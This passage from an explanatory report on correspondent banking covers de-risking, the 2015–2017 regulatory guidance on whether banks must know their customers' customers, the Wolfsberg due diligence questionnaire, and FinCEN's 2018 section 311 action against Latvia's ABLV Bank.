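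Some of the replacements proved fragile. *The new iron curtain*, an article in the trade finance magazine GTR, quotes a description of banks in the former Soviet region that, before 2022, had no large American or European bank to supply them with dollars and relied on a Russian bank instead. They lost that access after the invasion of Ukraine. A bank that reaches the dollar system through another bank can lose access because of what that bank or its government does.

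### Migrants and charities

A money transfer company poses much the same difficulty for its bank as a respondent bank does, and its customers each send only small sums. Charities working in war zones may be even less attractive to banks, because they bring in few fees and must pay people in places where checks are hard to carry out. FinDev Gateway's *Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries*, which summarises a 2015 report by the Center for Global Development, lists migrants' families and people who depend on aid in conflicts among those most likely to suffer.

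Losing these services can seriously affect a whole country. Rice and von Peter cite Somalia, where remittances were worth more than a quarter of GDP. More often, the services continue but cost more. They also cite a World Bank study of eight emerging economies, which found that local banks and money transfer companies coped with fewer and sometimes more expensive correspondents, with limited effect on the wider economy.

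The cost of sending money home has fallen in most countries, including those that lost correspondents. But every country where it rose had lost correspondents, and costs generally fell less where more correspondents had left. Smets puts the worldwide average cost of sending $200 in early 2025 at 6.5 per cent, or $13.

Senders who find banks too expensive may use informal cash networks or unregulated crypto-assets. Rice and von Peter note that remittances to most countries increased between 2012 and 2018 despite the loss of correspondents, and suggest that some of the money may have moved outside the banks. They can't confirm this, because informal payments leave few records. If they are right, de-risking has hidden some payments from every bank in the chain, including the one that knew the customer.

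### Attempts to slow the closures

The first international proposals were meant to reduce the cost of due diligence. In 2016 CPMI recommended shared databases, known as KYC utilities, in which a respondent could file its documents once for many correspondents. It also promoted the Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code that distinguishes companies with similar names. A pan-African database called Mansa followed in 2018. CPMI warned that these tools would not settle how far due diligence should go, nor immediately help banks that had already lost access.

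A shared file lowers the fixed cost that makes small banks less profitable to serve. In the earlier example, a saving of just over $5,000 would make the account profitable again. Sharing the file does less to reduce the expected penalty, because a correspondent that relies on a mistaken file may still be penalised for the payments.

The BIS has tested a more ambitious idea in Project Mandala. The sender's bank runs all the checks that apply to a payment and attaches a digital "proof of compliance", which the other banks can verify without repeating the checks. According to Smets, the project has tried this with sanctions screening and rules on the movement of capital, which involve comparing a payment with a list or a written rule. Proving that a bank has correctly identified a company's owners would be harder, and a regulator would still have to let the correspondent rely on the proof.

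In April 2023, the US Treasury published a strategy on de-risking, as Congress had required in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. The Treasury identified profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions. It found that smaller money transfer companies, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through their correspondents most often had difficulty. It recommended more consistent supervision and explored longer notice before a bank closes an account, but the strategy did not require any bank to keep an account open.

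American policy on account closures then shifted to domestic customers. In August 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". The order required regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for banks that had refused customers because of their political or religious beliefs or their lawful business. In October the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proposed a rule to stop examiners from criticising banks over reputation risk.

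A foreign respondent might gain a little from this if its correspondent had worried mainly about bad publicity. But the correspondent would still have to pay for due diligence and could still face a penalty for poor controls. An account that brings in $90,000 and costs $95,000 would remain a candidate for closure, whatever examiners say about the respondent's reputation.

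## Regulators say that banks need not know their customers' customers, 2015 to 2017

While banks were closing accounts, many told regulators that they did not know whether they had to check their respondents' customers. FATF, the American agencies and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision answered between June 2015 and June 2017. All three said that banks generally did not have to, but attached conditions. The banks replied that the conditions brought back much of the work.

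### FATF drops an exception

FATF gave the first answer in *Drivers for "de-risking" go beyond anti-money laundering / terrorist financing* (2015), a short statement of 26 June. FATF said that banks had to do due diligence on their respondents, as Recommendation 13 already required, but not "as a matter of course" on the respondents' customers. It added that there would be "exceptions in high risk scenarios" and gave no examples.

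The exception covered the cases that banks most needed to understand. A New York correspondent was more likely to worry about a respondent that served other banks in a badly supervised country than about the depositors of a savings bank in Norway, and the statement did not help with such respondents. In *We support Financial Action Taskforce work on de-risking drivers*, the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, drew banks' attention to the passage. The financial industry welcomed FATF's clarification but asked for more, according to the web page for FATF's *Guidance on Correspondent Banking*.

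FATF gave a fuller answer in its guidance of October 2016. In paragraph 3 it wrote that there was "no expectation, intention or requirement" for a correspondent to do due diligence on its respondent's customers. FATF omitted its 2015 exception for high-risk scenarios from this statement. It also left out the exception, along with the words "as a matter of course", when it summarised the 2015 statement in the next paragraph.

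A bank could reasonably conclude that the exception no longer applied, but FATF did not say it had withdrawn the exception. FATF also described the guidance as non-binding and left national authorities free to regulate correspondent banking under their own laws.

### Knowing how the respondent knows its customers

In paragraph 21 of the same guidance, FATF says that a correspondent should know about any nested relationships and where the nested banks do business. The respondent should format its payment messages so that every party appears in them. The correspondent also needs its own way to detect nested banks that the respondent has not disclosed, and it must follow up when it finds one.

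FATF goes further in one phrase, which says it wants the correspondent to be "duly informed" about "the operations/transactions of the customers of the nested institutions". The importing firm with the $40,000 payment is such a customer, and it is two banks away from New York. FATF probably meant a general picture of these transactions, because a literal reading would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 3, and a complete payment message would supply part of the information anyway. But a lawyer who read the sentence after a scandal might take it literally.

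The correspondent should also understand how the respondent controls its nested relationships. FATF suggests looking at whether the respondent's monitoring covers the relevant risks, whether staff review transactions by hand, how accurate any software is, and whether the respondent has enough resources. Wachovia, with its team of three, would have had trouble showing that it had enough resources.

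This is a middle position between ignoring the respondent's customers and checking each of them. The correspondent has to understand how the respondent checks its own customers. For the importing firm's payment, this works roughly as follows.

| Party | What the New York bank should know in advance | What it can ask if the payment looks unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Regional bank (respondent) | Its owners, business, supervision and controls, including its checks on nested banks | Why it considered the payment reasonable |
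| Local bank (nested) | That the regional bank serves banks of this kind, and where they do business | How long the regional bank has had it as a customer, and how risky it considers it |
| Importing firm | Only the general types of customer whose payments use the account | Its owners, the source of its money and the reason for the payment |

FATF demands more for payable-through accounts. If the firm could write its own cheques on the New York account, the correspondent would need procedures for identifying the firm as the ultimate user, as well as the assurances from the respondent that Recommendation 13 requires.

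The middle position depends on the correspondent's ability to judge another bank's controls from a distance. FATF wants the correspondent to confirm that those controls are independently audited. For riskier respondents, the correspondent might read the audit, interview the compliance officers or visit. But according to The Clearing House and the Institute of International Bankers' *Revised annex on correspondent banking* (2017), respondents often refuse to share internal audit reports, which can contain confidential information from their supervisors. The two associations argued that redacted reports would add little to what correspondents already learned from questionnaires.

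FATF also recommends a written agreement on how the correspondent will monitor the respondent's due diligence, and suggests separate accounts for nested payments where appropriate. A separate account would let the New York bank distinguish nested payments from others, but only if the respondent routed each payment through the right account. FATF accepts that correspondent relationships rest on "mutual trust".

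### What the American agencies promised

On 30 August 2016, shortly before FATF issued its guidance, the U.S. Treasury and federal banking agencies published the *Joint Fact Sheet on Foreign Correspondent Banking*, which stated that existing regulations contained "no general requirement" for due diligence on a foreign bank's customers. The Charity & Security Network described the fact sheet as an attempt to dispel the "myth" that banks must know their customers' customers.

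The U.S. Treasury and federal banking agencies qualified this almost immediately. A correspondent had to consider how much it needed to know about a respondent's markets and types of customer. To report suspicious activity and comply with sanctions, it might also have to request more information about the activity behind the respondent's transactions.

Much of the fact sheet was about penalties. The agencies denied having a "zero tolerance" philosophy and said that about 95 per cent of the compliance deficiencies that examiners found were corrected by banks without any enforcement action. The largest penalties, they said, generally followed a sustained pattern of serious violations.

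The 95 per cent figure was of limited comfort to correspondents because it covers deficiencies of every kind, many of them probably minor, and does not show how often a serious failure in correspondent banking led to a penalty.

The OCC then issued guidance on closing accounts. According to Mondaq, the guidance said that banks decide whether to keep or end a relationship, and that the OCC does not direct them to drop whole categories of customer without regard to risk. It also told banks to keep a clear record of why and how they closed an account. The guidance made a hasty closure somewhat harder to defend, but it did not protect a bank that kept a risky respondent. The law firm Vorys (2017) complained that regulators were now encouraging a business that their own rules and penalties had hindered for years.

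### The Basel annex

The Basel Committee published a draft annex on correspondent banking in November 2016 and the final version on 7 June 2017. According to the Committee's *Sound management of risks related to money laundering and financing of terrorism* (2017), the annex was meant to be consistent with FATF's guidance. It included an updated list of risk indicators. In a press release, *Rules on combating money laundering and terrorist financing in correspondent banking* (2017), the Committee promised banks "clearer guidance".

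The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has since replaced the annex with a consolidated text, published in January 2026, that still states the central rule in two ways. The Committee writes in one place that correspondents "are not generally required" to do due diligence on their respondents' customers, and in another that there is "no requirement or expectation" that they will. The word "generally" allows for an exception, but the Committee does not describe one.

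The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's current text is more practical about nested banks than FATF's guidance. The Committee suggests that a correspondent consider how many institutions the respondent serves, what kind they are, and whether they are in the respondent's own country, which the respondent may know well. It also suggests considering how well the respondent checks its nested banks' controls. The correspondent can do most of this without knowing the nested banks' names.

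The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is much stricter when a bank relies on another institution to check one of the bank's own customers. The bank must then obtain the documents, review the other institution's work periodically and address any extra risk that arises if that institution relies on a third. Some countries prohibit such chains. The New York correspondent relies on the local bank's checks in a similar way, but these conditions do not apply because the firm is not its customer. The amount of checking therefore depends on who counts as the customer, even where the risk that the first bank made a mistake is the same.

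### Whose confusion was it?

The existing rules supported the regulators' position, since no general rule had ever required a correspondent to investigate every customer of a respondent. FATF said the term KYCC had caused "a lot of confusion". It also cited a 2016 survey showing that banks sometimes ended relationships solely for reasons of profit. A bank that wanted to close an account for commercial reasons might find it convenient to blame an unclear rule.

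The confusion extended beyond banks. In comments on a consultation draft, FATF objected that one paragraph "implies that the FATF standards require KYCC as a matter of course", and proposed a correction based on its 2015 statement. FATF's comments appear on the website of the Bank for International Settlements, so officials probably wrote the draft. FinCEN's remark in the Wachovia case about the exchange houses' own customers had also made it less clear whether banks had to know their customers' customers.

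Examiners may have demanded more than the published rules did. The World Council of Credit Unions told FATF that examiners often pressed its members not to serve money transfer businesses, according to American Banker's *WOCCU Comments on AML/CFT Customer 'De-Risking' Issues*. This evidence about KYCC is indirect, because those businesses would have been the credit unions' direct customers, and it comes from an interested party. It helps explain why a denial from a regulator's head office might not reassure a compliance manager who expected an examination soon.

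### Guidance does not bind a prosecutor

The banks set out their objections in two letters to the Basel Committee, both dated 22 February 2017. In the first, The Clearing House and the Institute of International Bankers pointed out that many of the larger American banks had received severe public penalties for failures in correspondent banking, some of them in criminal settlements. They argued that no risk-based system could catch all illicit activity, and asked the Committee to make clear that a bank that followed the Committee's principles in good faith would be in compliance. IIF and BAFT, a trade association for banks in international payments and trade finance, made a similar request in the second letter, *Revised annex for correspondent banking to the BCBS guidelines* (2017).

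The U.S. Treasury and Federal Banking Agencies had already acknowledged in their fact sheet that banks might also face criminal charges from the Department of Justice, typically only when there was enough evidence of wilful wrongdoing. The department was not among the agencies that issued the fact sheet.

The Basel Committee did not give the promise, which could not have bound prosecutors anyway. A promise might also have encouraged banks to work through the list of risk indicators mechanically, which both letters warned against in other contexts. The banks were therefore right that the guidance offered no safe harbour, but this does not show that prosecutors would punish a correspondent merely for having no files on its respondents' customers.

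The Bancrédito case of 2023 suggests that FinCEN, at least, did not go that far, since it objected to payments that staff had not analysed, not to missing customer files. But one civil case is weak evidence of what a prosecutor would do.

### When does a question become KYCC?

The banks also objected to the work involved. IIF and BAFT argued that the proposed checks on nested relationships would often be onerous and "border, again, on requiring KYCC". The Clearing House and the Institute of International Bankers said that a correspondent could realistically evaluate the respondent's programme for checking nested banks, but not the nested banks themselves.

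FATF says that requesting information about the customer behind a flagged payment "does not amount to a requirement to conduct CDD" (customer due diligence). But its sample questions are much the same as those a bank asks when it opens an account.

These requests cover far fewer customers than KYCC would, however. If a respondent has 50,000 customers and the New York bank asks about 200 of them in a year, the bank learns about 0.4 per cent of them, and only after something has drawn its attention to them. It also gets its answers from the respondent and, unlike with its own customers, has no general duty to verify them from independent documents. The banks were right that the result resembles KYCC for those 200 people and firms, but the regulators were right that it does not for the other 49,800.

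IIF and BAFT also pointed out that a correspondent cannot force a respondent to reply, and that privacy law in the respondent's country may forbid a reply. They objected to draft wording that made the correspondent responsible for ensuring prompt replies. In the current text, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision makes the respondent responsible for replying promptly and acknowledges that the law may limit what a correspondent can obtain.

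The associations also appear to have secured a smaller change. The draft called for correspondents to gather enough information "to fully understand" a respondent's business, and IIF and BAFT asked the Committee to delete "fully" because a national regulator might read it as requiring KYCC. The current version of that sentence omits the word. The Committee kept the term "nested", despite requests in both letters to replace it with "downstream" because of its bad reputation.

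Some uncertainty remained after 2017. In a joint response with the Wolfsberg Group, the IIF (2020) still listed legal obligations that were "either unclear or divergent" between countries as one reason banks turned customers away. That complaint covers much more than KYCC, but it is consistent with the banks' argument that international clarification helps only as far as national authorities follow it.

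FATF does not appear to have revised or replaced its October 2016 *Guidance on Correspondent Banking*. The guidance's web page showed no later version in September 2025, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision still cited the 2016 document in the text it published in January 2026. However, FATF revised the payment information rules in June 2025, so a correspondent now has to read the guidance's passages on payment messages alongside the newer rules.

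## A standard questionnaire for respondent banks: the Wolfsberg form since 2018

Regulators expect a correspondent to understand how a respondent checks its customers, including any banks among them. The correspondent usually starts by asking the respondent to describe its controls in a questionnaire. The big correspondents now share one, the Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ), which the Wolfsberg Group published in February 2018.

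The completed form is an attestation, like the American shell-bank certificate. It covers far more topics but gives a correspondent less legal protection. The Wolfsberg Group has never claimed that a completed questionnaire is enough to satisfy a regulator.

### Why 28 questions were not enough

The Wolfsberg Group has twelve member banks, according to PayAtlas, a payments industry website. Its standards often shape what banks expect of one another, though they are not law.

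The Wolfsberg Group published its first principles for correspondent banking in 2002 and a questionnaire of 27 questions in 2004, and added a 28th question, on training, in 2014. By then, according to the Group's *The Wolfsberg Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ) Publication Guidance* (2018), most banks had a completed copy on their websites, but correspondents no longer learned much from it when they took on a new respondent. Correspondents had written longer questionnaires of their own to satisfy stricter regulators, so a respondent with accounts at five of them might have to describe the same controls in five different ways.

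In 2015 CPMI recommended that the Wolfsberg Group identify the information every KYC utility should collect. The Group combined its members' questionnaires with those of two utilities and removed the duplicates. It also dropped questions that would have produced documents nobody reviewed, which suggests that some correspondents had been collecting documents they didn't use.

British and American regulators commented on the draft and wanted each legal entity to complete its own form. Previously, one set of answers had covered a whole banking group. HSBC's New York bank, for example, would have learned little about the controls at HSBC Mexico from answers about the group's policies.

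The Wolfsberg Group released the questionnaire in October 2017 but held back wider publication until it had written guidance, as the National Law Review's *Wolfsberg Group Updates on Correspondent Banking DDQ* (2018) reported. The Group did not expect correspondents to finish moving their existing customers to the new form before the end of 2019.

Version 1.4 followed on 10 February 2023. It added a fraud section, and questions about whistleblowing and online-only banks, according to Treliant, a consultancy. The Group also expanded the questions on higher-risk customers, transaction monitoring and data quality.

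It is unclear whether a version later than 1.4 exists. The declaration in China Construction Bank's *Wolfsberg Group Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire 2025* (2025), completed for its New York branch, appears to be labelled "V1.5", but the Wolfsberg Group's *CBDDQ/FCCQ FAQs V3.0* still treats 1.4 as current. The labels are not always reliable, because one page of the 1.4 form has a footer left over from version 1.3.

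### What the respondent completes and signs

The form has 14 sections and 132 numbered questions, many with several parts. The first sections cover the respondent's ownership and products, its programmes against money laundering and bribery, its written policies and its risk assessments. Later sections cover customer due diligence, monitoring, payment information, sanctions, training, internal testing, audit and fraud. Twenty-eight of the questions are only for confirming that the answers hold for the respondent's branches or for adding comments.

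The head of the respondent's correspondent banking business and its senior officer for anti-money laundering or financial crime both sign the declaration. In 2018 the Group made the officer's signature optional. Having both signatures makes it harder for the business side to promise controls that the compliance side knows do not exist.

Each signatory of the Wolfsberg Group's form (2023) certifies that the answers are "complete and correct to my honest belief", and the respondent undertakes to update them at least every 18 months. The Group recommends a review every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after a material change. Respondents do not have to replace a completed form when a new version of the questionnaire comes out.

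The respondent can send the form directly to a correspondent or enter its answers in a KYC utility. HSBC's *AML CBDDQ Questionnaire* (2023), for example, is an extract from a registry run by SWIFT. It lists HSBC Bank USA's answers, with the bank's explanations beside some. The extract dates from three weeks after version 1.4 of the form appeared but still uses the older numbering.

The Wolfsberg Group does not require banks to publish their completed forms, because criminals could study them for ways around a bank's controls. Some banks publish theirs anyway, so outsiders can compare their answers.

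### Nine questions about downstream relationships

Question 19 covers the respondent's products. Nine of its parts, 19 a1a to 19 a1i, concern nested access. They cover, in turn, domestic banks, foreign banks, and money transfer and payment companies. For each group, the respondent states whether it provides correspondent services, whether it allows downstream relationships, and whether it has "processes and procedures in place" to identify them.

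Community Bank Bangladesh, which was founded in 2018 and is owned almost entirely by a police welfare trust, completed the *Wolfsberg Group Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ) V1.4* (2025). Clearstream, a European company that settles and holds securities for other financial institutions, completed the same version of the form.

| Question | Community Bank Bangladesh | Clearstream |
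|---|---|---|
| a1d: correspondent services for foreign banks? | Yes | Yes |
| a1e: downstream relationships with foreign banks allowed? | No | Yes |
| a1f: processes to identify those relationships? | Yes | Yes |
| a1g: correspondent services for regulated money transfer businesses? | Yes | No |
| a1h: downstream relationships with money transfer or payment companies allowed? | No | No |

A correspondent can conclude from Clearstream's answers that Clearstream's bank customers may themselves serve other banks. These nine questions do not cover how many such banks there are, where they operate or how carefully anyone checks them, so the correspondent has to ask about that separately.

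Community Bank Bangladesh appears to be the simpler case, but its answers show only that it does not permit downstream relationships. A customer bank could break that rule without telling it. The answer is still a useful baseline. If a payment plainly came from a bank further down the chain, it would contradict the answer, and the correspondent could ask about that payment and compare the reply with the signed statement.

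Neither set of answers shows which institution is the safer respondent. One that allows nesting and supervises it closely may present less risk than one that prohibits nesting and never checks for it. VKB-Bank in Austria, which provides correspondent services to domestic banks, reports that it does not allow them downstream relationships but has no process to identify any. A "No" to nesting may therefore rest entirely on trust in the customer.

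The questionnaire's use of "downstream" is also ambiguous. In its principles, the Group calls an arrangement "downstream" when a respondent provides correspondent services to other financial institutions. By that definition, Community Bank Bangladesh has downstream relationships, since it serves domestic and foreign banks, yet it answers that it allows none. It may mean that its customer banks cannot serve other banks, or that they cannot use the accounts it holds abroad. The wording of the question on domestic banks, which is whether they may themselves "provide downstream relationships", supports the first reading.

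The difference matters for the importing firm's $40,000. The regional bank keeps an account for the firm's local bank, so it must answer "Yes" to providing correspondent services. If it then answers "No" to having downstream relationships, a hurried analyst in New York might conclude that no other bank uses the regional bank's account there.

### Policies, activities and working controls

Some questions cover whether the respondent has a policy, such as a ban on accounts for shell banks, and others cover whether it carries on an activity, such as offering payable-through accounts or serving foreign banks. The form is much weaker at showing whether the respondent's controls work, which a correspondent also needs to know.

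The questions closest to performance mostly concern whether the respondent measures it. The respondent states whether it keeps figures on overdue customer reviews and whether it follows up adverse audit findings, but not how many reviews are overdue or what the auditors found. It gives the date when it last tested whether its sanctions-screening software finds true matches, but not the result. It also confirms that it has a process for answering requests for information "in a timely manner", without giving an average response time.

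A respondent bank can truthfully report on the questionnaire that it has a process for identifying downstream relationships, even if that process has never identified one. The correspondent would learn more by asking how many nested banks the respondent knows about, how many it discovered for itself in the past year, and how many it removed.

Policy questions also do little to distinguish even very different banks. In the section on the money laundering programme, Community Bank Bangladesh answers "Yes" to all fifteen parts of the question about minimum standards. ING-DiBa, a large online bank in Germany, answers "Yes" to fourteen of them in its *Wolfsberg Group Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ) V1.4* and "Not applicable" to the one on cash reporting. Both banks answer "Yes" to all fourteen parts of a later question about their policies and procedures.

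This may mean that both have the policies any licensed bank should have. If so, a correspondent can still use the questions to identify the rare bank that lacks those policies. But the questions are little help in deciding where to send its investigators.

The figures on staff are more informative. Community Bank Bangladesh has 501 to 1,000 employees, of whom 1 to 10 work full-time in its compliance department. This gives the correspondent a reason to ask how such a small team identifies nested banks, but it does not prove that the bank's controls are weak, since it may have few foreign payments to check.

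### One form in place of many

The form's most practical advantage is that a respondent can complete it once and give it to every correspondent. In its *CBDDQ Publication* (2018), the Wolfsberg Group expected this to make due diligence cheaper and, in the longer term, to have positive effects on de-risking. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because savings on the fixed costs of due diligence matter most to small respondents.

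Nobody has shown how large the saving is. Banks did lose correspondents more slowly in 2022 than in 2017, but the form was only one of many things that changed in those years. The Wolfsberg Group lets correspondents ask additional questions outside the template, so a respondent might complete the standard form and still receive five supplementary ones.

Standard questions make it easier to compare banks and to notice when a bank changes its answers. If a respondent allowed no nesting last year and allows it now, the correspondent can see the change without rereading the whole file. Comparison is less reliable when a bank's comment contradicts its answer. ING-DiBa answers "Yes" to having compared its policies with American standards, then comments that its Dutch parent does not maintain such a comparison. An analyst or a computer that reads only the "Yes" would miss the discrepancy.

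Community Bank Bangladesh likewise reports both that it revises its policies every other year and that it updates them at least annually. The second answer may include extra reviews it conducts after a rule change. These two discrepancies show that a bank's officers can sign a form containing inconsistent answers that its correspondents have not made them reconcile, but they don't show how often banks give false answers.

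### What a signature is worth

If a respondent's signed answer proves false, the correspondent can close the account with a documented reason, and a prosecutor can use the form as evidence that the respondent deceived the correspondent. This deters a named officer who knows the truth, although the deterrent did not exist in this form when Danske Bank's Estonian branch misled its correspondents.

The declaration limits that deterrent. An officer who certifies an "honest belief" has not lied if a subordinate gave him the wrong information. The respondent also declares that it "complies with / is working to comply with" the Wolfsberg principles, so a bank that has only begun to adopt them can sign truthfully. The correspondent must also first discover that an answer is false, which is difficult when the respondent holds most of the evidence.

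The form may also reward paperwork over enforcement. In 2018 the Group insisted that there were "no correct or incorrect responses", but it required an explanation for every "No", so an officer who wants to finish quickly or avoid awkward questions has a reason to answer "Yes". A bank can give that answer to many questions once it has written a policy, which takes far less time and money than training staff to enforce it. The Group responds that the questionnaire is only the first step in assessing risk, and that correspondents must judge the answers for themselves.

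### Checking the answers

The Wolfsberg Group's *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking* (2022) describes the steps that should follow the questionnaire. Someone from the correspondent should visit a new respondent unless other measures suffice. Where appropriate, the correspondent should also speak to the respondent's staff, review the respondent's controls and corroborate the findings. For riskier respondents, it should consider the types, scale and location of the nested institutions, and how far the respondent examines their controls.

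The Wolfsberg Group wants a bank that clears euros for a bank in another EU country to treat that bank as a foreign respondent, because supervision and enforcement may differ between member states. European law does not go this far.

Under the principles, correspondents should also consider comparing a respondent's earlier statements about its programme with what they observe. This is the most useful check on the questionnaire, since the correspondent has some of the evidence itself. It can see how long a respondent that promises timely replies takes to answer, and it can look for unfamiliar banks in the payment messages of one that says it allows no nesting. But it cannot observe how the respondent identifies the owners of its own customers, and a respondent that strips names from its messages would defeat the comparison.

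An independent auditor could examine what the correspondent cannot. Respondents already state on the form how often internal and external auditors review their programme, and Community Bank Bangladesh reports yearly reviews by both. But these reviews do not necessarily test the answers on the form. To check the answer on nested banks, an auditor would have to sample accounts that other banks hold with the respondent, trace payments through them, and see whether staff had noticed any further bank behind the customer.

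The auditor could then confirm or correct the answer without releasing the underlying files. That would partly overcome respondents' refusal to share internal audit reports. One validation could also serve many correspondents, so the cost need not be repeated for each account.

An audit of the respondent's answers has its own weaknesses. The respondent would normally choose and pay the auditor, and a sample of accounts might miss the one that matters. An answer that was correct in January can also be wrong by June if the respondent has taken on a new customer bank, even though its signed form still has a year to run.

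## The action against Latvia's ABLV Bank, 2018 to 2024

The US Treasury can order American banks to shut out a foreign bank that it suspects of laundering money, even if that bank reaches them only through another bank's account. In February 2018 its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed such an order against ABLV Bank in Latvia. ABLV collapsed within days, and FinCEN never made the order final.

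### What section 311 allows

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury act against a foreign bank only if it finds "reasonable grounds" for concluding that the bank is "of primary money laundering concern". The Treasury consults the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, and considers how much criminals use the bank and how much legitimate business the bank does. It does not need a conviction or a judge's approval.

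The Treasury can then impose one or more of five "special measures". These bind American financial institutions, so the Treasury needs no authority over the foreign bank. Under the first four, American institutions must keep extra records or collect and report extra information. The fifth lets the Treasury forbid correspondent and payable-through accounts that involve the foreign bank, or set conditions on them.

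FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2018) contained the finding against ABLV, which FinCEN had already made, and the proposed ban, which was open for comment until 17 April 2018. American banks would have a new legal duty to refuse ABLV's payments only if FinCEN issued a final rule.

Banks had good reasons to refuse ABLV's payments anyway. A bank that handled one after the announcement could hardly tell an examiner that it had been unaware of the risk. It would earn the same fee as before, with a much greater chance of a penalty. The foreign banks that gave ABLV access to dollars could lose their own American accounts, which were probably worth far more to them than ABLV's business. ABLV's depositors could also read the announcement, and any bank can fail if enough depositors ask for their money at once.

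### What FinCEN alleged

ABLV, established in 1993, was Latvia's second largest bank by assets in early 2017, with about $4.6 billion. It specialised in foreign customers, typically companies controlled by people in Russia and other former Soviet countries. Such business was common in Latvia, where non-residents once held around 40 per cent of bank deposits, according to *Cleaner, Smaller and Emptier*, an article by the Latvian investigative journalism group Re:Baltica.

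FinCEN acknowledged that banking for non-residents is not inherently suspicious. It claimed, however, that people at ABLV had "institutionalized money laundering as a pillar of the bank's business practices". Its main allegations, which ABLV denied, were these:

- ABLV's own risk rating classed 90 per cent of its customers as high-risk. Most were shell companies in places that keep ownership secret. From 2012 into 2017, foreign shell companies made transactions worth tens of billions of dollars through the bank.
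- ABLV offered its customers laundering schemes, and its employees produced some of the fraudulent documents to support them.
- Some customers dealt with parties connected to North Korean organisations under American and UN sanctions. A few of those organisations helped North Korea to buy or export ballistic missiles. ABLV was still handling transactions related to North Korea after it announced a "No Tolerance" policy towards the country in summer 2017.
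- ABLV's managers used bribery to influence Latvian officials.
- ABLV frequently failed to answer other banks' questions about the payments it was processing.

FinCEN also linked ABLV to the theft of more than $1 billion from three Moldovan banks in 2014. Criminals had taken over the banks partly with loans from offshore companies that had accounts at ABLV.

The 90 per cent figure shows that ABLV knew what kind of customers it had, so it could not blame its weak checks on poor information. Wachovia had been in a similar position with the exchange houses it rated "high risk". The figure does not show how many of ABLV's customers broke the law.

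The unanswered questions matter most for the banks further along the chain, which depended on ABLV for information about its customers.

### Closed accounts and open access

By February 2018 ABLV had no accounts at American banks, several of which had closed its accounts on their own initiative. It instead kept dollars at other foreign banks that had accounts in the United States. According to FinCEN, "many" American institutions were still processing ABLV's transactions through those accounts.

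A bank that had dropped ABLV as too risky could therefore still be moving money for ABLV's shell companies.

The existing rules did little about this. The shell-bank ban did not cover ABLV because it had a headquarters in Riga and a supervisor. A New York correspondent was expressly required to ask about nested banks only if the respondent that held ABLV's dollars had one of the riskier kinds of licence.

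### How the ban would have reached down the chain

Suppose the importing firm's local bank were ABLV, and ABLV sent the firm's $40,000 through a larger regional bank with an account in New York. Under the proposed rule, the New York correspondent would have had to do the following:

1. Refuse to open or keep an account for ABLV itself, including its branches and its subsidiary bank in Luxembourg.
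2. Notify the regional bank, if the correspondent knew or had reason to believe that it served ABLV, that it must not give ABLV access to its New York account.
3. Screen the payments that passed through all its foreign correspondent accounts for references to ABLV.
4. Take reasonable steps not to process any payment that involved ABLV.

In FinCEN's model notice, the correspondent warned that if it found ABLV's transactions in the account, it would have to prevent ABLV's access and might close the account. American law did not directly require the regional bank to drop ABLV, but the regional bank would have had to choose between keeping ABLV as a customer and keeping its New York account.

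The regional bank would not have had to sign a certificate, because FinCEN neither required nor expected one from respondents. The New York bank could send the notice by email as long as it kept a record. Respondents do sign certificates about shell banks, but a bank willing to hide ABLV's payments might also have signed a false certificate.

FinCEN expected the screening to find a payment that "on its face" named ABLV as the originator's or beneficiary's bank, or mentioned ABLV in another way that ordinary screening would detect. Banks could use their existing sanctions software. Whether the screening worked would have depended on how intermediary banks had handled the payment information.

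| How the firm's $40,000 reaches New York | Bank that the message names for the firm | Would the screening find ABLV? |
|---|---|---|
| ABLV uses the regional bank, which passes on all the details | ABLV | Yes |
| ABLV uses a second intermediary, and both pass on all the details | ABLV | Yes |
| The regional bank replaces the firm's and ABLV's names with its own | None | No |
| The firm first moves the money to its account at another bank and pays from there | The other bank | No |

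In the second case, this method has the advantage of working with any number of banks between ABLV and New York, as long as the message is intact. The correspondent does not need a list of those banks.

When a respondent strips ABLV's name from payments, however, the notice is likely to fail along with the screening. The New York bank would rely mainly on seeing ABLV's name in the regional bank's payments to learn that the regional bank served ABLV. Without it, the New York bank might have no reason to send the notice.

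FinCEN had rejected milder measures, such as extra record-keeping, partly because ABLV processed transactions "designed to obscure the transactions' true nature". Such concealment also makes it harder to enforce a ban that relies on finding ABLV's name. The ban would still have been stronger than record-keeping, because it put the regional bank's own account at risk.

The ban applied only to ABLV, not its customers, so a shell company with an account at another bank could go on using dollars. Similarly, when Lloyds dropped its Iranian customers in 2003, most of them moved to Credit Suisse.

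### The bank fails before the rule exists

FinCEN's proposal appeared in the US government's official journal on Friday 16 February 2018. By the following Monday, Latvia's bank regulator, on the instructions of the European Central Bank (ECB), had ordered ABLV to stop all payments, according to The Baltic Times' *Several former high-ranking ABLV Bank employees charged with laundering EUR 2.1 billion* (2022). The public still had eight weeks to comment on the proposed ban.

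On 23 February the ECB determined that ABLV and its Luxembourg subsidiary were failing or likely to fail. According to FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2024), the notice that later ended the case, the ECB based its decision on an abrupt wave of withdrawals and a growing lack of access to dollars. The notice says payments were stopped after this decision, but whichever came first, ABLV's customers lost access to their money within about a week.

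ABLV's shareholders voted on 26 February to liquidate the bank, according to the Latvian news site Jauns.lv (*Latvija slēgs līgumu ar Luksemburgu*). The regulator approved the liquidation in June, and the ECB withdrew ABLV's licence in July.

ABLV stopped making payments in every currency, a broader effect than FinCEN had expected. FinCEN had noted that the bank also held accounts in euros, yen, sterling and other currencies, and that a ban on American accounts would not prevent legitimate business in those currencies.

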